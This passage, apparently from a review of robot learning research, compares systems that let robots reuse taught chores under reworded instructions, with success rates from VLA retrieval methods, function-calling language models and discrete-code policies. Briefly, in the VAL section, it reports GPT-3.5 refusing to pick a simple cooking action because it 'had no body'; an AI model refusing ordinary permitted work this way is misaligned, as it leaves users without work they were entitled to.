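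Later systems changed what the search compares. In *VICTR*, Macesanu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate how far the robot has got with the task and retrieve a moment from the same stage. On eight new tasks with a real robot, this succeeded 23.8% of the time, compared with 15.0% for searching by image and 6.2% for fine-tuning on other tasks without retrieval. They removed RICL's blending step because the newer model π0.5 succeeded only 0.5% of the time with it.

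Jang, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *RA-VLA*, search with both the image and the instruction, and train the search to bring together moments that led to similar movements. They also found that a VLA tends to ignore the recordings and repeat familiar behaviour, so they add a penalty during training:

penalty = max(0, m − (error with random recordings − error with relevant recordings))

A model that does not use the recordings makes the same error in both cases and receives the full penalty m. RA-VLA's success rate on new tasks was 17.6 points higher than the best earlier method's in simulation and 20.8 points higher on a real robot.

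Putting recordings in the input can also make a model perform worse. *ICI-VLA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that retrieved examples lowered the LIBERO success rate of VLA-0, a VLA that outputs movements as text, from 94.5% to 71.5%. The paper's own system, trained with some of the movement tokens hidden to discourage copying, reached 97.7% with the same examples.

*StellaVLA*, by Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), is the closest of these systems to the exemplar parser because it searches by the wording of the instruction. It retrieves one recording and adds a written plan with a description of each step and movement. Most of the benefit comes from the text, since success on LIBERO stayed at 98.8% without the images but fell to 92.9% without the text.

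These systems need very different numbers of recordings:

| System | What the search compares | Recordings for a new task |
|---|---|---|
| RICL | camera images | 20 in the main tests, at least 10 |
| VICTR | progress through the task | 10, with little gain beyond about 5 |
| RA-VLA | images and instructions | 3 in simulation, 4 on a real robot |
| ICI-VLA | instructions, images and robot positions | 3 examples at a time, from a library of about 11,200 recordings that may include the same tasks |
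| StellaVLA | instructions | 1 |

All of these systems first train on many other recordings, so the smaller numbers don't mean that a VLA can learn a chore from one example as a grammar does. In their tests, the robot also mostly performs the same task shown in the recordings it was given, such as moving a plate, though objects may be in new positions. The tests therefore measure whether the robot can repeat a taught task in a slightly different scene, not whether it can apply a lesson with a mug to a tomato.

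One experiment with StellaVLA comes closer. Xu and colleagues changed the colour of the objects in one real-robot task, and both the colour and the kind of object in another. StellaVLA's average success rate fell from 80% to 75%, while that of a similar model without retrieval or the added language training fell by 25 points. But StellaVLA had already trained on recordings of the original tasks, and each average comes from 20 attempts. The robot never succeeded at putting blocks in a different drawer, a task absent from its training.

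A very capable general model may benefit less from recordings. In a small pilot study, Macesanu and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the same ten recordings per task. The model put a square on a peg in one of five attempts with the recordings and one of five without. It never completed a harder sorting task, with or without them. It correctly identified the objects and what to do with them but had trouble with precise movements, and recordings of other successful attempts apparently did little to help with this.

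StellaVLA's results also show that success depends heavily on retrieving the right example. On LIBERO-Goal, where the task can't be inferred from the scene, it succeeded 99.6% of the time with a recording of the right task, 24.8% of the time with no recording, and never with a recording of the wrong task. The correct instruction was in the input each time, so the model was evidently relying on the recording to determine the task. If "clean the mug" retrieved a recording of drying, the robot would probably dry the mug.

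Xu and colleagues did not clearly test for this kind of error. On the reworded instructions in LIBERO-Plus, StellaVLA succeeded 95.3% of the time, compared with 87.0% for the similar model without recordings. But the evaluation supplied a recording of the same task, so the score doesn't show whether the search could have found that recording from the new wording.

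## Language models that call taught procedures

The exemplar parser uses the similarity of two vectors to determine whether "clean" means the taught "wash". A large language model can instead read a list of the taught commands, each with a short description, and choose among them. The robot stores the steps of each chore as a function, a named procedure with slots for its arguments, so the model doesn't have to write them out.

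### One lesson as a function

After the lesson with the coffee mug, the library of such a robot might contain this entry:

- Name and arguments: wash(obj)
- Description: "Wash an object in the sink."
- Body: goto(obj); pickup(obj); goto(SINK); put(obj, SINK); toggle(FAUCET)

The language model's input lists the functions and the known objects. If the user asks, "Could you give the plate a quick clean?", the model should write wash(PLATE). Ordinary software then replaces obj with PLATE and runs the function's body. The model isn't involved in this last stage, so wash(PLATE) always expands to the same five steps, however the user worded the request.

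In principle, this gives the robot both properties. The argument lets one lesson apply to other objects, as a slot does in a grammar, and the language model handles variations in wording. But errors can enter at four points.

| Stage | Right result | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Forming the function from one lesson | wash(obj) | wash(), which always fetches the mug |
| Choosing the function for "clean the plate" | wash | pickup |
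| Filling its arguments | PLATE | MUG, because the last request was about the mug |
| Deciding whether to act on "wash the table" | "not sure" | wash(TABLE), or an invented plan made of primitive actions |

The first error happens once, during the lesson, and affects every later request. The others can happen on any request, and because language models usually choose their output with some randomness, the same sentence may work once and fail another time. The exemplar parser abstains when the nearest lesson is too far away, but a language model has no such limit unless a designer adds one.

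### Vocal Sandbox

Grannen, Karamcheti and colleagues built a system of this kind for a real robot arm in *Vocal Sandbox* (2024). Three of the five had also worked on the exemplar parser. The system uses GPT-3.5 Turbo with function calling, which keeps the model's output in the form of valid calls to listed functions. The model's input contains the request, the current library and the conversation so far. If no function fits, the model is supposed to say so and ask for a lesson, for example with "I am not sure how to pack; could you teach me?"

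Users can teach the robot in three ways:

- **Speech** adds a function. A user who wants the robot to pack candy in a gift bag tells it to pick up the candy, go above the bag and drop it. This becomes pack(obj), with the body pickup(obj); goto(GIFT_BAG); release().
- **A click on the camera image** adds an argument. Given "Grab the green toy car", the model can match "grab" to pickup. Since pickup takes an object, it infers that the green toy car is an object missing from its list, and the user clicks on the car to show where it is. The researchers call the clicked point a keypoint.
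- **A demonstration** adds a movement. The user guides the arm by hand once, and the system fits a curve to the motion that it can adapt to new start and end points and new speeds.

When a user teaches by speech, the language model writes the function's name, arguments and description. A mechanical procedure then replaces the candy with `obj` in the body, much as the exemplar parser does. The user's request mentioned the candy and the bag, but only the candy became an argument, so `pack` can put a toy car in the bag but can't put anything in a drawer. That suits someone filling gift bags, though the single example would also have fitted a function with two arguments.

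A screen shows the plan and the robot's next action, such as which object it will grasp, and the user can cancel before the robot moves. Users can easily catch a wrong choice of function this way, so the study can't show how safely the robot would act on its own interpretation without this check.

Eight people with no special expertise each filled four gift bags with each of three versions of the system. Of the two comparison versions, one allowed no teaching, and the other let people teach functions by speech but not correct the robot's low-level skills with clicks. Every bag needed candy, Play-Doh, a toy car and a card, which the participant copied out by hand while the robot packed. The study took 23 hours of robot time, and participants taught 17 new behaviours, or about two each.

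With the full system, participants spent 22.1% less time actively supervising the robot than with the comparison versions. A single command triggered 19.7% more low-level skills, and skills failed 67.1% less often. Grannen and colleagues report statistically significant differences in skills per command (against the version without teaching) and in failures (against both), but not in supervision time. In one place they also describe the 22.1% as faster task completion, which is a slightly different measure.

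The drop in failures is mostly evidence that the clicks helped. The version with spoken teaching alone still had significantly more skill failures than the full system, because a robot that knows the steps for packing fails if it can't find the candy. Finding objects was a weak point throughout. On images from the study, the system's own vision model located the right object only 69.4% of the time, compared with 15.9% for GPT-4 Turbo.

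The vision model had particular trouble with Play-Doh. Participants noticed this within the first two bags, and some taught a function called assemble_bag that left the Play-Doh until last. They could then write the card without interruption and step in only at the end. This is good evidence that people can work around a robot's failures when they can see which part is failing.

It is weaker evidence of one-shot generalisation. Reusing assemble_bag requires only memory, since the function packs the same objects every time. One participant used pack for the toy car, but the researchers didn't report how often taught functions worked with new arguments or wordings.

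The best examples of both come from a second experiment, in which one of the researchers spent two hours making a film with Lego figures while the robot moved the camera. In the paper's main example, the user demonstrated a tracking shot around the Hulk once, and the model later translated "push in on Loki and then track around the tower" into zoom_in(Loki); track(Tower). The model also turned "slowly" and "quickly" into different durations for the same pan. The robot carried out 40 new commands and used taught movements to shoot 43% of the film's 232 frames without further help. However, the user was an expert on the system, and the paper gives no count of misunderstood requests.

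The follow-up system *ProVox* (Grannen, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2025) moves the teaching to before the robot starts work. The user names a function, describes what it should do and builds its body from a menu. The user can then type test sentences to see which function the model calls; "Put the cereal bar in my lunch", for instance, should produce pack(cereal). This lets people check a few rewordings before a mistake can cause damage.

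ProVox also lets different users divide a chore differently. In the paper's example, one person teaches a single packing function, while another teaches reaching for an object and putting it in the bag as separate functions, so they can check the grasp first. In a user study with a real robot, people packed lunch bags 38.7% faster with ProVox than with a system like Vocal Sandbox. But ProVox also suggests the next step without being asked, so the taught functions may account for only part of the improvement.

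### VAL

In *VAL* (Lawley and MacLellan, 2023), the language model has a narrower role. The system learns to play a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. If the user says "cook an onion" and VAL doesn't know how, it asks for the steps, then asks about any it doesn't recognise, until every step is defined by its two primitive actions, moving to an object and pressing the space bar. An ordinary algorithm runs this conversation and stores the steps. GPT handles only small language tasks, such as matching a phrase to a known action.

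The researchers divided the work this way because a language model used without the rest of VAL often produced actions that did not exist, such as washing a knife in a game that has no washing. GPT-3.5 also sometimes responded that it could not choose a cooking action because it was a language model and had no body. VAL automatically replied to these refusals with a reprimand, which happened 29 times during the user study.

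VAL can check a proposed match by having GPT turn it back into English and compare the result with what the user said. For example, GPT sometimes matched "get an onion" to moving to the onion. In English, that match becomes "go to the onion", which doesn't paraphrase the request, so VAL should reject it and ask for an explanation.

In the study, 12 people instead approved or corrected GPT's decisions. Their responses give separate figures for several of the points where errors can occur, which makes VAL unusually informative.

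| GPT's decision | Approved by users |
|---|---|
| Splitting a sentence into steps | 93% |
| Matching a step to a known action | 82% with GPT-3.5, 97% with GPT-4 |
| Choosing the objects | 88% |
| Deciding which arguments of a new action can vary | 81% |

GPT-4 was most reliable at matching and least reliable at deciding what can vary, as one might expect when a single example fits several rules. It sometimes held constant an argument that should have varied, and sometimes turned something that never changes, such as the pot, into an argument.

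If the errors were independent, VAL with GPT-4 would split a one-step request correctly, match it and choose the right objects only about 79% of the time (0.93 × 0.97 × 0.88). This estimate may be too high for varied wording, because participants often repeated easy commands such as "press space", and every repetition counted towards the approval rates. The participants were also all experienced programmers.

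Lawley and MacLellan later worked out what the paraphrase check would have done. It would have accepted 79% of the matches that users approved and only 1% of those they rejected. Applied to 100 matches proposed by GPT-3.5, these rates give roughly the following results:

| | Accepted | Rejected, so VAL asks for an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right match | 65 | 17 |
| Wrong match | 0 | 18 |

The check would therefore have prevented nearly all the wrong actions, at the cost of 17 unnecessary questions.

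Nine of the 12 participants taught VAL the whole task of making and serving onion soup. After learning to cook an onion, VAL should also be able to cook a tomato, but nobody in the study asked it to. The approval rates are therefore evidence about natural wording, but the study did not test one-shot generalisation.

### Practising before writing the function

Tziafas and Kasaei (2024), in *Lifelong Robot Library Learning*, approach generalisation from one example by having the robot practise. Their system, LRLL, receives an instruction with code that carries it out and code that checks whether it worked. GPT-3.5 then proposes variations on the instruction, such as other colours or directions, and writes programs for them. LRLL runs these programs in a simulator and stores the successful ones. It then groups programs with the same structure, and GPT-3.5 writes a function for each group.

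These variations provide the contrast that a single lesson lacks. When the researchers skipped the practice and had the model write functions directly from the demonstrations, it usually wrote one function per instruction, which is close to memorising the lesson.

| Version | Success on new combinations of tasks (%) |
|---|---|
| Full LRLL | 88.1 |
| Practice, but no new functions | 80.6 |
| Demonstrations in a fixed prompt | 65.1 |
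| New functions, but no practice | 51.3 |

Functions written without practice were worse than no new functions. GPT-3.5 is old, and a current model might do much better, but the result is a reason not to assume that a language model will find the right arguments by itself.

LRLL also comes closest to a test of one-shot generalisation. The researchers gave one demonstration per instruction and then changed attributes such as colour. LRLL succeeded 97.1% of the time, compared with 91.9% for the same language model with the demonstrations in a fixed prompt. Its success rate was 86.6% on new instructions, but these were not matched rewordings of the old ones, so the figure doesn't measure lexical flexibility. The "teacher" was a program that supplied working code, which is much more precise than a person's explanation of a chore.

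The system retrieves earlier examples whose instructions are similar to the new one, which required a good embedding model. Smaller embedding models tended to retrieve instructions that mentioned the same object but were for a different task. A kitchen robot with this weakness, told to "clean the mug", might look up how to fetch the mug.

*SkillComposer* (Woods and Seifi, 2026) uses a language model to write programs for a simulated care robot, and creates reusable functions from real repetition instead of practice. Each time a program passes its checks, an algorithm looks for sequences of actions that it could replace with a function to shorten the whole collection of programs. Replacing a sequence that occurs only once wouldn't shorten the collection, so the system avoids guessing from one example, but it also doesn't add a reusable function after one lesson.

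SkillComposer also does more checking than most systems before it acts. A second language model judges whether each program does what the user asked, and ordinary software checks the program's form. After five failed attempts, the system reports an error instead of running anything. Twelve people with little or no experience of robotics or programming tried both SkillComposer and a plain language model. Woods and Seifi report higher success rates and better usability with SkillComposer, and in their separate experiments the checking made the largest difference. Participants chose their own wording, but the study didn't compare different wordings of the same request.

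Users can do some of this checking themselves. *SHRIMP* (2026) shows people a plan's primitive actions and a simulated run, then lets them revise the plan in ordinary language. In a user study, showing the plan this way made people feel more in control and made the system seem more transparent.

### Remembering corrections

A user may find it easier to correct a robot than to explain a whole chore. *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023) presents DROC, a system that learns from such corrections. In one example, a robot told to put scissors in a drawer reaches for the scissors while the drawer is still shut. The user tells it to open the drawer first. GPT-4 changes the plan, then stores the general lesson that the robot has only one arm.

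DROC also saves details of movement, such as where to grip a handle after the user has said "move a little bit to the right". When a similar task comes up, GPT-4 picks out relevant memories by their descriptions, and DROC chooses among them by comparing images. The images matter because two drawers with the same name may have different handles, and a grip that suits a knob may not suit a horizontal bar.

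The researchers corrected the robot on one task and counted the corrections it needed on a related one. For example, after learning from shoes that the same types of clothing belong together, it had to sort clothes onto shelves. DROC needed 0 to 0.67 corrections on average, depending on the type of knowledge, while a version that only retrieved old plans needed 1 to 1.5. The test was small, with three trials per scenario, and three of the researchers acted as the users in the experiments on movement.

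DROC shows that one correction can be useful beyond the task in which the user gave it. But DROC stores advice for the language model, which writes a new plan for each request, so the robot may carry out the same chore differently next time. A taught function would prevent this variation.

The four main systems tested different parts of the problem:

| System | New wording | Reuse after one lesson |
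|---|---|---|
| Vocal Sandbox | not measured separately | people reused taught functions, but there is no success rate for new arguments |
| VAL | users judged matches for whatever they typed | not tested |
| LRLL | new instructions, but no matched rewordings | new attributes after one demonstration and practice in simulation |
| DROC | not tested | fewer corrections on related tasks |

### Current models on a humanoid robot

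Most of these systems used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and current models are far more capable. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on ten household and industrial tasks, using a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. For each task, a model had five practice episodes, from which it kept only the notes and code it wrote, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41.

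Performance depended heavily on the task. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none of them got any laundry into the washing machine. Current models could probably choose the procedure wash(PLATE) much more reliably than they could wash a plate by controlling the hands directly.

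Anthropic similarly found that language models mostly failed at driving a robot's joints directly but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. This favours giving the language model a library of functions, so that it chooses the procedure and other software handles the movement.

The humanoid test doesn't show how well such a library would handle a user's lessons. The scenes varied in room, lighting, layout and details such as the melody, but the test didn't vary the wording of a request. The models also built up their own code from five rounds of practice, without a person teaching the robot, which is closer to LRLL than to a single explanation from a user. Outside robotics, Artificial Analysis tests models on tool calling and on whether their decisions stay the same when the options are reworded.

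## Robot policies in which only one part reads the words

When a language model writes wash(PLATE), the software that carries out the steps never receives the user's sentence. Some recent robot policies build the same separation into the neural network. One part reads the instruction and turns it into an internal code, and the parts that move the arm receive only the code. If "turn on the stove" and "switch on the range" get the same code, the rest of the policy can't treat them differently. Handling rewording therefore depends on whether the first part assigns the right code.

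Such a code resembles the program that a semantic parser produces. Both consist of a limited set of symbols, and a person can check either one before the robot moves. But engineers choose the symbols of a program, and a program such as GOTO Mug has an obvious slot for the object. A network learns its own codes, so people have to work out afterwards what each one stands for, and a code may have no separate place for the object.

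### How CoBoVLA works

Arora and colleagues built CoBoVLA, a VLA with 250 million parameters, from three parts:

1. A text encoder turns the instruction into a step code, which is six numbers that each have 32 possible values. A command with two steps gets two step codes.
2. A planner combines the step code with the camera images and the robot's position, and writes a chain of action codes. Each action code stands for a short movement, such as lowering the open gripper.
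3. An actor turns the action codes into motor commands. It uses the images too, but receives neither the instruction nor the step code.

The text encoder learned from pairs of sentences that ask for the same thing, which required no new robot recordings. Its training loss is low when the code for one sentence predicts both the code and the words of the other, so encoding details found in only one wording doesn't help reduce the loss. A language model wrote the 27,222 training sentences, including more than 100 for each of the ten LIBERO-Goal instructions.

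For each of the six numbers, the encoder computes a vector and then replaces it with the nearest of 32 stored vectors. This rounding removes small errors, but a larger error gives the planner a completely different command. Suppose the stored vectors were just the numbers 0 and 1. Wordings that produce 0.1 and 0.3 would both become 0, so the planner would receive exactly the same input. A wording that produces 0.6 would become 1, and the planner would receive a different command.

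To test whether rounding helps, Arora and colleagues trained another planner on the unrounded vectors. It succeeded on 65.5% of 200 sampled rewordings, compared with 77% for the planner with rounded codes. It also did worse with the original wording (82 successes out of 100, compared with 93), so rounding seems to help with more than rewording. Each result comes from a single training run.

### What happens when the code is wrong

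CoBoVLA succeeded 91.4% of the time with the original LIBERO-Goal instructions and 81.1% of the time on the 4,092 rewordings in LIBERO-Para. Because the step codes are readable, the researchers could separate the rewordings by the codes the text encoder produced for them.

| Text encoder's output | Rewordings | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right code | 3,459 | 91.0 |
| Right code plus an unnecessary second step | 35 | 100 |
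| Code of another LIBERO-Goal task | 181 | 0 |
| Code of none of the ten tasks | 417 | 32.9 |

With the right code, rewording did essentially no harm. In the other three groups together, success was only 27.2%.

Synonyms for objects caused many of the errors, as they do in other VLAs. Of the 34 rewordings of "put the bowl on top of the cabinet" that replaced "cabinet" with "sideboard", 32 got the code for putting the bowl on the plate. The planner followed the other task in 175 of the 181 cases where an instruction got another task's code.

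CoBoVLA has no "not sure" output, but a designer could add one by rejecting any code that doesn't belong to a known task. On these figures, this check would have prevented 280 of the 772 failures but also blocked 137 successes. It would not have caught the sideboard error, because the code for the plate is valid.

Arora and colleagues describe CoBoVLA's 81.1% as the highest success rate reported on LIBERO-Para, but two months earlier Wang and colleagues had reported 82.24% for UnifoLM-VLA-0, though outside their strict comparisons. The models had different advantages, since UnifoLM-VLA-0 has 8.9 billion parameters and CoBoVLA's text encoder had trained on many other paraphrases of the same ten instructions. CoBoVLA's success rate fell less from the original LIBERO-Goal wording, by 10.3 points compared with about 15.5 for UnifoLM-VLA-0.

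The step codes also let CoBoVLA follow two-part commands, such as one to open the middle drawer and then put the wine bottle on the rack. It had no recordings of people doing two tasks in a row, yet it completed both steps in 78 of 160 attempts (48.8%). SmolVLA did not complete the first step in any of its 80 attempts. CoBoVLA's text encoder produced both codes in the right order 138 times, so most failures came later. When the robot had to open a drawer and then move an object, it usually knocked the drawer shut while reaching for the object.

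This result relied on a scripted movement that returns the arm to its starting position between steps. The researchers also used practice runs of the same 16 task pairs, from other starting positions, to tune the signal that ends a step.

### GSR and ParaVLA

*Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) separates language from control without training on paraphrases. Yin and Zhang argue that VLAs often represent a reworded task correctly but fail to turn that representation into the right movement.

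To test this, they compared the movement a policy predicted for a rewording with its movements for all ten original instructions in the same scene. The closest match was the right task 67.5% of the time for VLA-Adapter and 94.1% for π0.5, where chance is 10%. They also used eight of the tasks to estimate how rewording shifts VLA-Adapter's internal features, then removed that shift on the other two. Success rose from 55% to 90%, though in only 20 attempts. This is good evidence that the information was still there, because the correction didn't tell the policy which task to do.

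Part of the shift happens because VLA-Adapter's language model processes the instruction together with the camera image. When Yin and Zhang gave the language model the same dummy image throughout, while another part of the policy still received the real image, success on LIBERO-Para rose from 46.8% to 61.6%.

Their remedy, GSR, encodes the instruction with T5, which receives no images and whose weights stay fixed. They then train the movement-generating part from scratch, using only the original instructions.

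| Policy | LIBERO-Para before (%) | With GSR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 4.5 | 49.1 |
| VLA-Adapter | 46.8 | 70.9 |
| π0.5 | 73.6 | 75.6 |

In SmolVLA and VLA-Adapter, the original language model always receives the sentence "perform the task", so only T5 reads the user's words. This replacement is essential, as VLA-Adapter scored only 47.3% when it received the real instruction as well as T5's output. π0.5 still gives the instruction to its original language model and relies mainly on that model to interpret it. Its success rate stayed at 74.0% even when T5 received the wrong instruction.

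GSR removes much of the sensitivity to rewording without adding any wordings, which complicates the explanation that this sensitivity comes from training on one wording per task. However, the choice of encoder matters. *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?* (2026) reports that keeping a different text encoder, CLIP, fixed often made a policy do the wrong task on LIBERO-Goal.

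ParaVLA, a model with 0.33 billion parameters, processes language and vision separately and combines them only in the part that generates movements. Yin and Zhang call its robustness near-perfect because it succeeded 92% of the time with the original wording and 91% with a paraphrase. That test used one easy paraphrase per task, such as "switch the stove on". On the full LIBERO-Para, ParaVLA scored 72.5%.

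Neither GSR nor ParaVLA rounds its representation of the instruction to a discrete code. The part that generates movements therefore receives slightly different numbers for each wording and can respond differently to each. A person also can't read the system's interpretation of the instruction, whereas they can read CoBoVLA's.

Yin and Zhang also tested GSR on six tasks with a real robot. It succeeded 50% of the time with the original wording and 40% with mild paraphrases, while the unmodified VLA-Adapter never succeeded. With the original wording, GSR completed three tasks on every attempt and the other three on none, so wording was probably not the main obstacle there.

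### Rewriting the instruction or retraining on paraphrases

A designer can also leave the policy unchanged and reword the instruction before the policy receives it. Watts and Cui tested a policy on thousands of phrasings and had a language model summarise the results in 10 to 20 rules. One rule is to keep "plate" and never use "dish". When a user gives an instruction, a language model rewrites it once according to these rules.

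Rewriting instructions this way raised π0's success rate by about 4 to 6 percentage points on 12 tasks that weren't used to make the rules, a relative gain of 16 to 27% over starting rates of 23 to 26%. π0.5's success rate rose from 93.6% to 97.8% on tasks from its fine-tuning and didn't change on others. Rewriting takes roughly 4 to 20 seconds, depending on the language model, which is annoying when the chore is short.

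Some of the sensitivity doesn't fit any general rule. Adding "purple" to "eggplant" raised π0's success by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another. The rules also describe how one policy behaves, so a designer would have to check them again after replacing it.

Fine-tuning on paraphrases adds no step when the robot is in use, but its results vary greatly. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned SmolVLA on the paraphrases they had used for CoBoVLA's text encoder. Success on 200 rewordings rose from 8% to 36.5%, but success with the original wording fell from 83% to 67%. CoBoVLA reached 78.5% on the same rewordings, so the paraphrases alone don't explain its result.

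This comparison doesn't settle whether separate parts are generally better than fine-tuning, because SmolVLA is unusually sensitive to wording. In tests by Li and colleagues, the same kind of fine-tuning removed nearly all of OpenVLA's performance loss, though their paraphrases kept the objects' names. SmolVLA's small size probably doesn't fully explain its sensitivity. *CoTinyVLA* (2026), which describes another VLA with fewer than a billion parameters, reports that leaving paraphrases out of training lowered success on reworded instructions by 12.3 points. A fairer test would fine-tune a strong policy such as π0.5 on CoBoVLA's paraphrases and run it on LIBERO-Para.

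### Looking up the nearest known instruction

LIBERO-Para rewords only ten instructions. As Arora and colleagues acknowledge, a system could match each reworded instruction to the nearest of the ten originals and pass that original to a strong policy, but they did not test this.

A rough estimate suggests that it would be hard to beat. In Kim and colleagues' tests, π0.5 succeeded 97.6% of the time with the original instructions. If a wrong match always leads to failure, then

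success on rewordings ≈ share matched correctly × 0.976

| Rewordings matched correctly | Estimated success (%) |
|---|---|
| 75% | 73.2 |
| 84.5%, as with CoBoVLA's text encoder | 82.5 |
| 95% | 92.7 |

The matcher would need to be right only 83.1% of the time to equal CoBoVLA's score. CoBoVLA's text encoder does slightly better, and a current language model choosing from a list of ten instructions might do better still.

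Li and colleagues tested only the matching, without running a robot policy on the results. On LIBERO-Spatial, the matching failed for a quarter of the rewordings that changed the sentence structure. The ten instructions in that benchmark differ only in how they describe the location of a bowl, so they are probably harder to tell apart than those in LIBERO-Goal.

Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, applied a similar idea to a policy. In their system, w²VLA, a language model translates each request into a skill from a fixed list and the name of an object. On LIBERO-Plus, its success rate was 88.6% with both the original and the reworded instructions. The researchers gave the policy exact object positions from the simulator, but did so for both wordings.

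This evidence makes a high LIBERO-Para score a weaker sign of language understanding, because choosing one of ten known tasks may be enough to earn it. It is also encouraging for designers of robots with a fixed list of tasks, since a matcher is easy to build and can abstain when no known instruction is close to the command. Commands for tasks not yet on the list are harder to handle.

### Teaching these policies a new command

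None of the results so far involves learning from a single taught command. CoBoVLA's planner and actor learned the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks from 428 recordings, or about 43 per task. Retraining the text encoder takes minutes, but it only lets the robot understand new ways of asking for movements it already knows. A new movement would require more recordings and further training of the other parts.

A chore made of familiar steps might be easier to teach. The robot could store the user's sentence with a sequence of step codes, much as the kitchen system stores a definition. CoBoVLA's results on two-step commands make this plausible, although Arora and colleagues didn't try it. To reuse the lesson with another object, however, the robot would have to know which part of the code to replace. Four of the published codes show the difficulty:

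| Task | Step code |
|---|---|
| Bowl onto cabinet | 16 16 16 27 16 16 |
| Bottle onto cabinet | 16 16 16 17 16 16 |
| Bowl onto plate | 13 13 13 27 13 13 |
| Bottle onto rack | 13 13 13 17 13 13 |

The training gave each of the ten instructions its own code, but it did not give each number the same meaning in every code. In the first two rows, the fourth number seems to stand for the object, with 27 for the bowl and 17 for the bottle. But changing 27 to 17 in the code for putting the bowl on the plate gives the code for putting the bottle on the rack. The number 27 also appears in the code for turning on the stove, which involves no bowl.

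By contrast, w²VLA has explicit slots for the skill and the object. It encodes them separately, uses the object's name to find the object in the image, and then uses the skill to determine the movement. In one real-robot experiment, the researchers recorded 16 demonstrations of the robot rotating a carrot and 16 of it moving a banana back. They then asked it to rotate the banana and move the carrot.

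Across four such experiments, w²VLA scored 91.7% on the swapped commands, compared with 38.2% for π0.5. The score weights choosing the right object, using the right skill and completing the task equally. π0.5 usually chose the right object but repeated the movement it had learned for that object. With objects absent from its training, such as a soda can, w²VLA still used the right skill every time but sometimes failed because the new shape required a different movement.

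This result depended on the training as well as the slots. In one of the four experiments, w²VLA scored 94.4% on swapped commands when the researchers had hidden some of the visual input during half of its training, and 58.3% when they hadn't. Without that step, the policy could still infer the skill from the object's appearance.

Of the policies in this section, w²VLA comes closest to learning a skill with a mug and then applying it to a tomato. But it learned each skill from 16 demonstrations instead of one, and its list of skills is fixed, so a user can't add "wash" by explaining it.

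Retrieval could make such additions faster. *Retrieve, Don't Retrain* (2026) describes a policy that searches a pool of demonstrations at every step, so a user can add demonstrations during a session without changing the policy's weights. *Robota-Embed* (2026) retrieves a video of a person or a robot to guide a policy. If a robot stored each new recording under a step code, the text encoder could find the recording when a user worded the instruction in a new way. But a recording of someone washing a mug shows only the mug, so the robot would still need a separate slot for the object before it could wash a tomato.
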